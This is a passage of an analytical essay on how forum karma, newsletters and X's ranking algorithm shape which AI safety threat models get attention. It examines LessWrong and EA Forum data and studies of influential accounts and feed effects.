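Votes did not help the recommendation engine distinguish good posts from clickbait. Readers seldom voted, and when they did, they seemed to vote on clickbait at least as much as on newer posts. They also voted less on old posts, though they may not have valued them less. The developers eventually relied partly on reviewing the recommendations themselves, and one of them rated the posts' quality seven out of ten.

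The team assigned readers at random, so the engine almost certainly caused the extra clicks, although the announcement doesn't give the number of readers or a margin of error. It is less clear how much the clicks matter, since a post about a threat model could get many of them with an alarming title even if it left most of its readers unconvinced.

In 2025 the team ran another randomised test, this time of its personalised feed. The developer explained in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* that he would rather judge the feed by how long people spent reading things they had found there, and how quickly it led them to something substantial, than by how long they spent scrolling. He also considered occasionally asking users whether they regretted the time they had spent. These would be much better measures than clicks. The team has since ended the test but doesn't seem to have published how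 the two groups compared.

### What carries over to a specialist forum

The effect of visibility should carry over best, because even an expert can't vote for a post she never sees. Votes on LessWrong may also have a stronger effect than votes on Reddit, since one regular can add nine or ten points at once, while the experimenters on Reddit and the news site added only one.

Downvotes could be especially damaging on LessWrong, where an early strong downvote can take a post off the main list before anyone upvotes it. On the news site, a downvoted comment stayed where it was, so readers could correct an unfair vote.

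It is much less certain whether a high score changes a specialist's opinion of an argument. Someone with technical training may notice a flaw that a casual reader would miss, but may still rely on the score to decide which long posts to read. The Music Lab suggests that people judge something for themselves once they have tried it, but the news-site experiment suggests that the crowd still influences them at that stage. Neither experiment involved arguments about systems that don't exist yet, where even a careful reader may be unable to tell who is right.

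In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to different feeds and found that rankings can affect beliefs in at least some settings. But a shift in political opinion over seven weeks is very different from a decision to spend two years on a research problem. None of the experiments on votes or songs followed people long enough to see whether early popularity affected their later work, or whether they dropped a popular idea sooner.

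### The missing experiment

LessWrong's team could test the effect of early votes by randomly giving some new AI safety posts extra points in their first hour and leaving others alone. It could remove the points after a few days so that no author gained karma unfairly. Reddit's design mixed the effects of score and position, so the team could separate them by raising only the displayed score of some posts and only the position of others. Reviewers who couldn't see the author's name or the score would rate every post, which would show whether the boost helped weak arguments as much as strong ones.

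Researchers would measure the important results over the next few years by counting citations and links, and by surveying readers about how likely they thought each threat model was and what they were working on. They could also give early votes to randomly chosen rebuttals, to test whether a prominent rebuttal makes people abandon an idea sooner.

A current trial, *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence* (Gaffney et al., 2026), offers another possible design. Its registered plan divides about 9,000 users of a news feed among nine groups, so that each of three ranking rules runs in three parallel worlds, as in the Music Lab. One rule is the feed's existing system, and the other two rank posts by interactions per view, much as a LessWrong user once proposed for comments. The researchers measure quality separately, from how people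 respond to the same posts in a chronological feed. They expect the new rules to reduce both luck and concentration but to put slightly weaker posts at the top.

Parallel worlds would be harder to maintain on LessWrong. Posts leave the news feed within 12 hours, but AI safety researchers discuss LessWrong posts for months with colleagues who might be in a different world. Randomising posts instead of readers would avoid most of this problem.

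Getting enough posts would be a bigger obstacle. Suppose 5% of AI safety posts lead to a new research project and an early boost raises this to 6.25%, the same relative increase as in the news site's scores. The team would need about 5,300 posts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If half of LessWrong's 80 or so new posts a week are about AI safety, that would take about five years.

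A stronger treatment would be quicker to test. Each week the moderators could pick six posts they would be happy to curate and randomly choose three to email to subscribers. If 20% of the posts that weren't emailed influenced somebody's later research and the email raised this to 35%, about 135 posts in each group would be enough to detect the difference, which would take 45 weeks. This experiment would measure the effect of an editor's choice, so early votes would still need a separate test.

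## What forum and newsletter data show about concentration

You need counts of real posts, votes and authors to see how attention is spread across a whole forum, because experiments on early votes don't show this. Few people have published such counts for AI safety, and most of those who have are users or staff of the forums.

### The LessWrong leaderboard

LessWrong ranks its users by lifetime karma. In May 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky was first with 161,838 points, about twice as many as Gwern, who was second with 81,865. The user ranked fiftieth had 15,875. The top ten had 41% of the top 50's points.

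That is concentrated, but less so than many rankings. Under Zipf's law, which roughly fits the sizes of cities, the second item is half as large as the first, the tenth a tenth as large and the fiftieth a fiftieth as large. LessWrong's second-ranked user fits this almost exactly, but the tenth had more than a quarter of Yudkowsky's total and the fiftieth had about a tenth. Yudkowsky is far ahead of a fairly broad group of regulars. The leaderboard gives no total for the site's 183,988 accounts, so these shares apply only within the top 50.

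The gaps in voting power are much smaller. Yudkowsky's strong vote is worth 13 points and the fiftieth user's is worth nine.

Lifetime karma is a poor guide to who has influence now. It never expires, so people keep their places on the list after they stop writing. It also includes comments, so someone who wrote two a day for ten years, at five points each, would have 36,500 points and rank 16th without ever having published a post. A researcher with ten posts at 300 points each would have 3,000 and rank far below the top 50, even if half the field had read all ten.

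*EA EDA*, a user's analysis of EA Forum activity in 2023, lists the ten people who earned the most karma that year. Six of them were also among the ten who wrote the most comments, but only two were among the ten who wrote the most posts. As people wrote more, their average karma per post or comment settled between 10 and 20. If that average hardly varies among busy users, their total karma mostly reflects how much they write.

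Some people also have more than one account. Viliam and Viliam_Bur, ranked 24th and 33rd on LessWrong's list, are probably the same person, whose combined points would rank eighth.

Karma inflation makes points from different years hard to compare, and LessWrong's voting rules have changed too. Until June 2018, every vote on the relaunched site counted at the voter's full strength, but users now choose when to cast a strong vote. Leaderboards add these points together without adjusting for either change.

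### Posts, authors and topics

Counts of posts avoid some of these problems. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how LessWrong's users discuss AI risk, concludes that participation was broad and that no small group dominated. It covers 901 posts from the year before and the year after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The posts had 454 authors, who wrote an average of about two each, and 1,622 people wrote 12,768 comments, an average of about eight each.

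But an average of two posts per author can hide heavy concentration. If 350 authors wrote one post each, the other 104 wrote 551, or 61% of the total. The figures also don't show whose posts were read, which determines how concentrated attention is. Most readers don't appear in them. *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters* estimates that LessWrong had about 100 readers for every commenter in 2024, or about 20 counting only regular visitors.

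The study also used a text classifier to sort 884 of the posts by the kind of danger they discussed. "Abstract" posts were about future threats, such as a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. "Tangible" posts were about current ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. The tangible share rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's launch to 39.5% afterwards. The classifier matched the researchers' judgement on 85% of a test sample, and many posts mixed the two kinds, so the size of the change is uncertain. More cautious versions of the analysis found a shift in the same direction. The timing suggests that an outside event moved people's attention from one group of threat models to another, and that the forum's rules played no part.

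The same study also reports that as many as 94% of authors wrote about both kinds of danger, but this is harder to accept. No more than about 350 of the posts were about tangible dangers, so unless many of those posts had several authors, at most 77% of the 454 authors can have written one.

In 2025 a burst of writing on LessWrong showed how authors compete for votes. It came during Inkhaven, a programme in which participants paid to spend their time writing and publishing roughly one post a day. *Metric Haven* reports that the number of posts on LessWrong rose from 477 to 749 while the programme ran. Just 24 people, 21 of them officially in the programme, accounted for the increase. The median karma of everyone else's posts fell from 16 to 13.

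If readers had cast the same number of votes and spread them evenly over the larger number of posts, a typical score would have dropped from 16 to about 10. So either people voted more, or they gave the new posts less than an equal share. One reader was tired of trying to keep up and was glad when the volume fell again. Karma varies from month to month for other reasons, so Inkhaven may not explain the whole drop, but this programme of two dozen people does seem to have taken some attention from other authors.

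Attention has also become more concentrated by topic. In 2021, none of LessWrong's main topics made up more than 30% of its posts. In 2022, especially from April, AI posts increased sharply while other topics stayed about the same, and the front page was soon often almost entirely about AI. AI's share was even larger among posts with higher karma.

AI safety became the most frequent topic on the EA Forum in March 2023. *EA EDA* ranks it first that year by number of posts but third by comments and by the total karma of posts, behind discussions of the effective altruism community and of how to build it.

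### Does karma track quality?

Testing whether karma tracks quality requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on how visible a post was. Stoddard (2015) tried to construct one for Reddit and Hacker News in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*. The published version, *Popularity Dynamics and Intrinsic Quality in Reddit and Hacker News*, defines an article's quality as the number of votes it would have received if the site had shown every article, without bias, to an equal number of users.

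Nobody can observe that number, so Stoddard estimated it from how fast articles collected votes over time. In outline:

expected votes in an hour = people who look at that position × share of them who would upvote the article

Suppose an article at the top of the page gets 12 votes in an hour when 1,000 people look at it, and one further down gets 6 when 300 people look. The second gets fewer votes, but 2% of the people who saw it upvoted it, compared with 1.2% for the first. The site doesn't record how many people look at each position, but articles move up and down the page, so comparing the same article's votes in different positions can separate the effect of the position from the effect of the article.

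Stoddard found that popularity on both sites reflected quality in this sense fairly strongly, which counts against the view that scores are mostly luck. However, articles that disappear after two votes provide almost no data, and they are the ones most likely to have been unlucky. Quality here means appeal to the site's voters, as it did in the Music Lab.

LessWrong's annual review comes closer to measuring what AI safety researchers would want to know, because voters look back on posts after at least a year. In *2019 Review*, Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team reported "little correlation" between a post's karma and its result in either of the first two reviews. He was pleased, because the review would have been pointless if it had produced the same ranking as karma.

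Karma may explain more than a little of the variation in review votes. In the first review, which covered posts from 2018, the correlation between karma and review votes was 0.355. Excluding one post that voters had marked down because of its author raises it to 0.425. A correlation of 0.4 would mean that karma accounts for about 16% of the variation.

Even this probably understates how well karma predicts long-term value across the whole site. Only 116 posts, a small fraction of the year's total, reached the 2019 vote, and most posts that people remember well enough to nominate have plenty of karma. Comparing only successful posts makes any correlation look weaker. Suppose the correlation across all posts were 0.7, and only the top 5% by karma reached the vote. If both measures followed a normal distribution, the correlation among those posts would be about 0.34, close to the actual figure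 for 2018. Karma could therefore be good at separating strong posts from weak ones but poor at ranking the strong ones.

However, some of the correlation may come from visibility rather than quality, because people mostly vote in the review for posts they have read, and they are more likely to have read posts with high karma. The review is also a noisy measure of quality, since only 88 people voted in 2019, and 61 of them had at least 1,000 karma.

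Threat models did well in that review. Among voters with at least 1,000 karma, the top two posts were Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", about how society might lose control to AI systems, and the introduction to "Risks from Learned Optimization", about models that acquire unintended goals during training. But success was concentrated here too, with Scott Alexander, Raymond Arnold and Abram Demski writing eight of the top 15 posts. This may be because they are very good writers, or because voters were more likely to read and remember posts by people they knew.

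One commenter was surprised that "Thoughts on Human Models" ranked so low on the list. "Thoughts on Human Models" argues that it may be dangerous to base AI safety on systems with a superhuman understanding of people, and the commenter considered it one of the five or so most important LessWrong posts for AI safety from the previous five years. A co-author was less surprised. He had been promoting the idea at conferences for several years, and thought it had failed to catch on mainly because he had no alternative to offer. Another researcher replied that he didn't find the arguments convincing, and the post's low rank doesn't settle which of them was right.

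The EA Forum held a similar exercise, the Decade Review, and *Karma Police* compares its results with the forum's karma rankings. The comparison used the top 150 posts from the review and the top 371 by inflation-adjusted karma, and found a correlation of 0.47. More than half of the review's posts, which people valued in hindsight, were missing from the karma list. That is more informative than the exact correlation, which means little because the analysis gave all the missing posts the same invented rank of 1,000.

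For *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable or underrated*, users marked the posts they had found most valuable. The organiser then looked for underrated ones by dividing each post's number of marks by its karma to the power of 1.5. A post with three marks and 25 karma scores 0.024, four times as much as one with six marks and 100 karma. This helps find neglected posts, but it can't show how common they are, because the formula favours low karma by design.

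### Broad appeal

*Karma Police* suggests that karma misses some valuable posts because most readers aren't experts on a given subject and vote on what they can understand and check. Everyone votes on posts about the community, but a specific, hard-to-verify criticism gets votes only from the few people who can follow it.

Suppose 1,000 people see two posts and each vote is worth one point. 400 of them feel able to judge a post about how the community treats newcomers, and a quarter of those upvote it, so it gets 100 points. Only 40 can follow a post about a flaw in a training method, and three quarters of those upvote it, so it gets 30. Among people who can judge each post, the second has three times the upvote rate, but it gets less than a third as many points. The ranking formula then shows the first post to more people.

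In 2022 all ten of the EA Forum's highest-scoring posts were about the community, although community posts received less than a third of the forum's karma. A newcomer who judged the forum by its top posts would have got the wrong idea of what people there usually discussed.

A net score also hides disagreement. If all votes are equally strong, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes has the same score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. The first has divided a large audience, while the second may have impressed every specialist who read it.

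The same pattern should favour threat models that anyone can picture over those that depend on the details of how training works. *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma* (Kniejski, 2025) provides some evidence of this from posts that appeared on both the EA Forum and LessWrong. Kniejski used a post's EA Forum karma as a proxy for its quality and modelled how much karma it got on LessWrong. AI safety posts did better on LessWrong than posts on other causes. Among AI safety posts, LessWrong karma rose most steeply with EA Forum karma for those about risks, predictions, stories and hypothetical scenarios.

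A vivid threat model would fit that category well. But the two forums share many readers, so broad appeal that inflates a post's score on one should also inflate it on the other. Kniejski's model shows which posts LessWrong's voters like, given that the EA Forum's voters liked them too, but it can't show that these posts are better.

Some people see nothing wrong with karma that rewards broad appeal, because a high score helps general readers find posts that are interesting and not too technical, and specialists can find technical work in other ways. This view is reasonable as long as nobody treats the score as a measure of how sound the argument is, and specialists do find the work.

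Writers may also respond to what gets rewarded. *Karma Police* gives the example of Nuño Sempere's review of a funder's $200 million programme on criminal justice reform, a subject outside his expertise. A friend of his guessed that the funder might have spent $1 million to $30 million less if Sempere had had a reason to write the review two years earlier. A correlation between karma and quality would miss this kind of loss, because unwritten posts have no karma.

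### Newsletters

Newsletters could make up for some of these failings, since an editor can choose a post that few people voted for. Selection is much less formal than on a forum and mostly reflects what one person or a small team thinks is worth reading.

Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter was the most systematic newsletter. He and a few collaborators usually added an opinion to each summary and put the most important papers and posts in a "Highlights" section at the top. An issue could include both a machine-learning conference paper and a LessWrong post, judged by the same person. Shah published retrospectives after one year and after three. Regular issues stopped in 2022, so the newsletter no longer affects which new ideas people see.

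Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes the newsletter Import AI. In each issue he picks a few research results and explains why he thinks they matter. He knows the industry from the inside, but he also has a stake in Anthropic, whose work and rivals he covers. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, writes its newsletter for people with no technical background. Transformer, edited by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, concentrates on AI policy and politics, so it is more likely to cover a new law than a new theory of how models acquire goals.

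Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly round-ups are the least selective. They are very long and quote many posts from X, with his comments on each. He also publishes them on LessWrong, where he had the sixth-highest karma in May 2026, so his email subscribers and people who find him on the forum's front page see the same person's choices.

Publishers usually measure their reach by the number of subscribers, which is an upper limit on how many people read an issue by email. Open rates also overstate reading, because some email programs load images automatically and the publisher's software counts this as an open. This may affect LessWrong's claim that more than half of its subscribers typically open its curation emails. Neither figure shows how many people read a particular item halfway down the page.

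Adding up different newsletters' subscribers can also mislead. Two lists with 10,000 names each might reach 20,000 people, or the same 10,000 twice. In the second case fewer people hear about an idea, but the overlap might do more to change minds if people need to meet an idea in several places before they take it seriously.

### When filters share a signal

How much newsletters correct a forum's mistakes depends on how their editors find posts. In the earlier example, two equally good posts, A and B, finished with 43 and 28 points only because one user with a lot of karma happened to open A early. Suppose three editors choose between these posts in turn, each with room for only one. Whichever post an editor picks gains 30 points from new readers before the next editor decides.

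If all three editors pick the post with the higher score, A gets every mention and finishes with 133 points, while B stays at 28. A's lead grows from 15 points to 105, although none of the editors learned anything new about either post. If the editors ignore karma and are equally likely to pick A or B, the post with at least two mentions finishes ahead, so B has a 50% chance of overtaking A.

The table also includes two other cases. In one, each editor picks the current leader 80% of the time. In the other, B is the better post, and editors who read both posts without looking at the scores choose B 70% of the time.

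| How the editors choose | A gets all three mentions | A finishes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Always the higher score | 100% | 100% |
| The higher score 80% of the time | 51% | 80% |
| Independently, posts equally good | 13% | 50% |
| Independently, B better | 3% | 22% |

Independent editors therefore usually reverse the early lead if B is better, while editors who always follow the score never do, however good B is.

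If the editors all relied on the score, readers who treat A's three mentions as independent endorsements make the same mistake as people who assume every follower in a cascade judged independently.

An editor can depend on karma without looking at a score. If she finds posts on LessWrong's front page, B may have dropped off before she arrives, and however carefully she judges, she is choosing only among posts that got enough votes to stay there. An editor who searches new conference papers, or asks researchers what they are reading, is more likely to find B.

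More votes don't necessarily solve the problem. *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020) describes a model based on an experiment in which people chose between two ranked options. In the model, the better option is certain to reach the top eventually only if it is better by a wide enough margin. The ranking mistakes that last should therefore mostly involve posts of similar quality. Such mistakes hardly matter to someone choosing what to read for the evening, but they could matter a good deal when a field is deciding which of two plausible threat models to study.

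### Who works with whom

Editors are more likely to choose independently if they belong to different circles. Nobody seems to have mapped who AI safety newsletter editors talk to, but a large study has mapped who writes papers together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that concentrates on present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. The study started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and narrowed them, first with keywords and then with a language model, to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics.

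Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. Based on these percentages, about half of all links would have joined people in the same field if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

The divide looks real, but the 83.1% figure may exaggerate it. Of the 4,564 authors in this group, 51% had published work that matched keywords from both fields. The three percentages are consistent only if every link joins two people who each count as either safety or ethics. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each one to a side. Either way, the calculation would miss much of the contact between the fields.

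Roytburg and Miller also found that a few people connect AI safety and AI ethics. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of bridging connections, but the detailed results rank authors instead of papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors, roughly 230 people, were on 88.1% of these chains.

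This dependence on well-connected authors is mostly what happens in any network with hubs, and not a sign that the link between the two communities is unusually fragile. When Roytburg and Miller kept the same network and shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 5% of authors were still on 86.4% of the chains. The difference from the real labels was statistically significant but less than two percentage points.

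The distance measure is better evidence of separation. 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random.

All of this data measures collaboration, not attention. A safety researcher may read ethics papers every week without ever writing one, and two people who have never worked together may subscribe to the same newsletter. Roytburg and Miller covered only conference proceedings, not preprints, so a threat model that spread entirely through LessWrong posts wouldn't appear in their data.

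## What studies of X show about influential accounts

An argument that does well on X can reach LessWrong through Zvi Mowshowitz's round-ups without anyone on the forum voting for it. Accounts with large followings are the obvious place to look for amplification on X, since one of their posts can reach tens of thousands of people in an afternoon. The number of people who see a post depends on software that the company changed several times in 2026.

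### How X fills the "For You" feed

"For You" is the feed that X's app shows by default. This section describes the version whose code X released on 13 August 2026. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the code is 10 to 15 times larger than X's previous release and includes the weights that X gives to different signals. X withheld the systems that use the AI model Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it doesn't want spammers to learn how to evade them.

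Whenever someone opens the feed, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Documentation that X (2026) published in May describes the two main sources. One, called Thunder, supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other, called Phoenix, searches everybody else's posts. It turns the user's past likes, replies and other reactions into a list of numbers u, turns each post into a list of the same length p, and looks for the posts with the highest value of:

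u · p = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ

A post that resembles what the user has reacted to before gets a high value, even if its author is a complete stranger.

A second Phoenix model then predicts how likely this particular user is to react to each candidate in various ways. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk-through of the August code, counts about 60 predictions per post. The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

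score = Σ weight × predicted probability of the reaction

The weights below come from Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site.

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Quoting the post | 5 |
| Sending it in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
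| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening an outside link in the post | 0.2 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

These weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to counts of what people have done. Social Media Today repeated a summary in which a copied link is "worth around 20 points", as if each copy added 20 points to the post's total. Others concluded that one report must cancel 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to correct this misreading. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a very large weight to make any difference.

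Suppose the model is scoring two posts about the same threat model for one user. One is a careful explanation. The user has a 4% chance of liking it, a 0.5% chance of replying and a 0.2% chance of copying the link, so its score is:

0.04 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 5 + 0.002 × 20 = 0.085

The other is provocative. The user has only a 2% chance of liking it but also a 2% chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.01% chance of reporting it:

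0.02 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 + 0.001 × 20 − 0.0001 × 234 = 0.107

In the ranking, a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like, whether the reply is angry or grateful. A provocative post can therefore rank higher than one the user is twice as likely to like.

The example leaves out viewing time, which adds 0.004 for each second the user is predicted to spend on the post. If the formula uses plain seconds, ten extra predicted seconds on the careful post would raise its score to 0.125 and make it the highest again. However, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against treating the weights as an exchange rate, because the result depends on how the model scales its predictions.

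A post that links to a long argument elsewhere is at a disadvantage. A user who is certain to open the link adds 0.2 to the post's score, less than half of what a user who is certain to like the post would add. Someone who wants people to read a LessWrong post may therefore reach more of them by summarising it on X, but many will then see only the summary.

Some evidence suggests that predicted reactions are a poor guide to what people want. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found the feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. According to 404 Media, Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, told users that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed. He added that X had since changed how it used that prediction.

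Another change may favour longer explanations. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced one model that predicts viewing time more accurately and another that identifies posts people are likely to read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X hasn't disclosed how widely it uses these models or how much they affect the ranking. It also notes that a heated argument can hold people's attention just as well as a useful explanation.

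### What a large following is worth

Follower counts don't appear in the main formula, and nothing in it resembles LessWrong's weighted votes. A well-known account gains mostly because its posts are among the candidates for far more people. It may also gain from the predictions, since the model learns from each user's history and could learn that someone usually responds to a certain author.

After adding up the predictions, the software multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author. In the example, the provocative post from a stranger would drop from 0.107 to 0.080, just below the careful post from someone the user follows. The same reduction applies to reposts and replies, even from accounts the user follows.

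If a well-followed researcher reposts a newcomer's threat model, the formula ranks the repost at three quarters of its score. She can avoid this discount by describing the threat model in her own post. She therefore has a reason to restate the idea instead of reposting it, which can hide where it came from.

Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that in July 2026 X also began to favour posts whose author and the user follow each other. The code adds 15 to the weight on replies, which raises it from 5 to 20 for original posts. Bier called this a "15x boost", but the weight is four times as large, and a post that the user probably won't reply to gains very little. If the user and the careful post's author followed each other, the post's score would rise from 0.085 to 0.16.

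AI safety researchers who follow one another should therefore see more of the posts that are likely to start a conversation among them. If people adopt a threat model only after hearing it from several colleagues, the bonus helps the idea spread within such a group but not outside it.

Other rules work against large accounts. When several posts by one author are candidates for the same feed, the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%. The software can also raise one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place among the 35 posts the user gets at a time. That is well down the page, but the post might not have appeared at all otherwise.

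Disapproval spreads less widely on X than on LessWrong, where a downvote lowers a single score that everyone sees. Antipov relays an explanation in X's code that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people with similar habits. If sceptics keep choosing "Not interested" on posts about a threat model, other sceptics will see fewer such posts, while enthusiasts may notice no change. Each group could then overestimate how many people share its opinion.

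### Two accounts that post AI papers

The best-known evidence that an account on X can affect research comes from Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*. They looked for accounts with large audiences that regularly posted new AI papers without mainly promoting their own work, and found only two, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. Between December 2018 and October 2023, AK posted 9,171 different papers, about five a day, and Komatsuzaki posted 1,273. AK had also posted 65% of the papers Komatsuzaki shared.

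For each paper, Weissburg and colleagues looked for a similar one that neither account had posted. It had to be free to read and come from the same year and the same conference or journal. It also had to fall in the same broad bands for its number of authors, its first author's citations and h-index, and the highest citation count and h-index among all its authors. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each.) They then used a language model to compare the titles and abstracts of the papers that met these conditions, and picked those closest in topic.

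| | AK | Komatsuzaki |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a match | 6,890 | 955 |
| Median citations, posted papers | 24 | 31 |
| Median citations, matched papers | 14 | 12 |
| Ratio | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Papers that Komatsuzaki posted had a median citation count two to three times higher than their matches. Weissburg and colleagues describe the posted papers as a whole that way, but the median for AK's papers, which made up nearly nine-tenths of the data, was about 70% higher. The study began with more than 8,000 papers, and 7,222 different pairs remained after matching.

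The main doubt is whether the two accounts picked papers that would have done well anyway. They can't have picked them for their citations, because half of the posts appeared within a day of the paper and 95% within a week. But a person who reads new papers every day can often tell which ones will interest the field. Komatsuzaki posted far fewer papers than AK and had the higher ratio. This could be because Komatsuzaki was choosier, or because followers paid more attention to an account that posted less often.

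Weissburg and colleagues compared the scores that conference reviewers gave the posted papers and their matches. Both papers had scores in 939 pairs, 13% of the total. The scores showed no clear difference between the two groups, so it is unlikely that reviewers thought the posted papers were much better. But reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and original enough to publish. A merely competent paper with a striking demonstration on a fashionable topic may attract both many citations and a post from a popular account.

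The topic matching was loose in places. In one of the pairs that Weissburg and colleagues print as random examples, the posted paper measures how much of their training text language models memorise. Its match is about data augmentation, adding altered copies of the training data. Both are machine-learning papers, but interest in language models was growing very quickly at the time, so the posted paper could have gained more citations than its match even if nobody had posted it on X.

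Timing may also have mattered. The accounts posted papers that were already online as preprints, often months before a conference published them. The matched papers only had to come from the same publication year, so some may have appeared online later and had less time to gather citations.

Posted papers were 19 percentage points more likely than their matches to be in the more-cited half of the sample (roughly 60% against 40%), 16 points more likely to be in the top quarter and nine points more likely to be in the top tenth. To try to remove the effect of any remaining differences in quality, Weissburg and colleagues subtracted the corresponding difference in review scores from each figure. For example, if posted papers had been three points more likely to be in the better-reviewed half, the 19 points would have fallen to 16. The corrected effects were smaller, but all were still clearly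 above zero.

This correction works only if whatever makes a paper popular raises its review scores as much as its citations. If novelty or hype affects citations more, the subtraction removes too little. The width of the error margins also suggests that the calculation used just the 939 pairs with review scores, so it is weaker evidence about the other 87%.

### Papers that scientists tweeted at random

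A trial can avoid selection bias by randomly choosing which papers an account posts. Trevor Branch and ten other life scientists in five countries ran such a trial with their own accounts. Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research 'fail to boost citations'* (2024) and the science magazine Cosmos both reported on it. The 11 scientists averaged about 20,000 followers each. Once a month for ten months, each of them posted a summary of one randomly chosen article and avoided posting about four others from the same issue of the same journal. The trial covered 110 posted articles and 440 controls.

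After three years, the posted articles had more than twice as much traffic on X as the controls. Their Altmetric scores, which combine mentions in newspapers, blogs and social media, were 81% higher on average, and people had downloaded the articles more often. The posted articles had only about 12% more citations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The trial gives good evidence that posting about an article causes more people to notice it, but the effect on citations remains uncertain. The scientists calculated that they might have needed almost 4,000 articles to tell whether a 12% difference was real. The smallest effect a trial can reliably detect shrinks with the square root of its size, so with 550 articles they could reliably detect only an increase of roughly a third. Under the usual assumptions for such calculations, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about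 10% to a rise of about 40%.

Branch and his colleagues concluded that widely tweeted papers get more citations because of the papers' "underlying value". That explanation fits their result, since the accounts in the trial didn't choose which articles they posted, and the large citation gap found in other studies mostly disappeared. But the conclusion is too strong, because the trial can't rule out a real increase of 12%, which would matter to most researchers.

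The trial would have clearly detected a 70% increase in citations, so a post from a typical academic account is unlikely to have that effect. Either the matched comparison exaggerates the effect of AK's posts, or those posts have a much larger effect than a biologist's, or both. Machine-learning researchers use X heavily and face thousands of new papers at every conference, so they may rely more on someone to sort through them. Life scientists may already follow the main journals in their specialty. Melissa Márquez, one of the 11, suggested in Times Higher Education that scientists use social media mainly to share research and seldom to find new results in their own areas.

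An earlier experiment also found that promotion on Twitter had no significant effect on citations or downloads, but sceptics objected that the people tweeting had few followers. An average of 20,000 followers answers that objection for ordinary academics, but not for AK and Komatsuzaki, whose audiences Weissburg and colleagues describe as much larger than those in previous research. In another experiment, Twitter promotion more than doubled citations, but the tweets also gave readers free access to the articles, which alone could explain the increase.

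The trial may underestimate what influential accounts achieve with papers they choose themselves. The 11 scientists posted about randomly chosen articles, while AK and Komatsuzaki post papers they expect their followers to want, and a recommendation probably works better when it suits its audience.

AK could settle much of this by listing ten papers worth posting each morning and posting a random half of them, the same design suggested earlier for LessWrong's curation emails. The list would reach 4,000 papers in about 13 months, though the citations would take a few more years to accumulate.

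Even a clear effect on citations would be weak evidence of an effect on belief. A researcher may cite a paper to disagree with it, or because it came up first when she needed a reference for a familiar point. None of these studies surveyed readers about whether a post had changed their minds.

### Feeds and political opinion

The best evidence that X changes what people think concerns politics. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran two simultaneous experiments on active users in the United States. In one, they switched a random group of users from the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, to the algorithmic feed for seven weeks. In the other, they switched a random group from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one.

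Switching the algorithm on made people use X more and made their opinions more conservative on some questions, such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. It didn't change which party they said they supported. Switching the algorithm off had little effect on people's views or whom they followed, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2026). Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had only switched algorithms off, which may be why they found no political effects.

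The explanation seems to lie in whom people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservatives and political activists and fewer from traditional news outlets. Some users started following the activists, and those who later switched to the chronological feed kept following them, so that feed still contained posts from accounts the algorithm had introduced.

This suggests that the effects outlast exposure to the algorithm by at least seven weeks. The evidence is indirect, though. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from the fact that long-standing users hardly changed when the algorithm stopped. They didn't change people's opinions with the algorithm, then remove it and follow the same people for months. The long-standing users had chosen the algorithmic feed or never left it, and may have differed from the others in how easily they change their minds.

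X has rewritten its ranking code since 2023, so today's feed could have larger or smaller effects. Political opinions also differ from opinions about threat models. Most Americans have heard the arguments for and against Trump many times, whereas someone reading about an unusual way AI training could go wrong may never have heard a counterargument. That reader could be easier to persuade, and also quicker to change her mind again when a critic replies.

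### Accounts that post about AI safety

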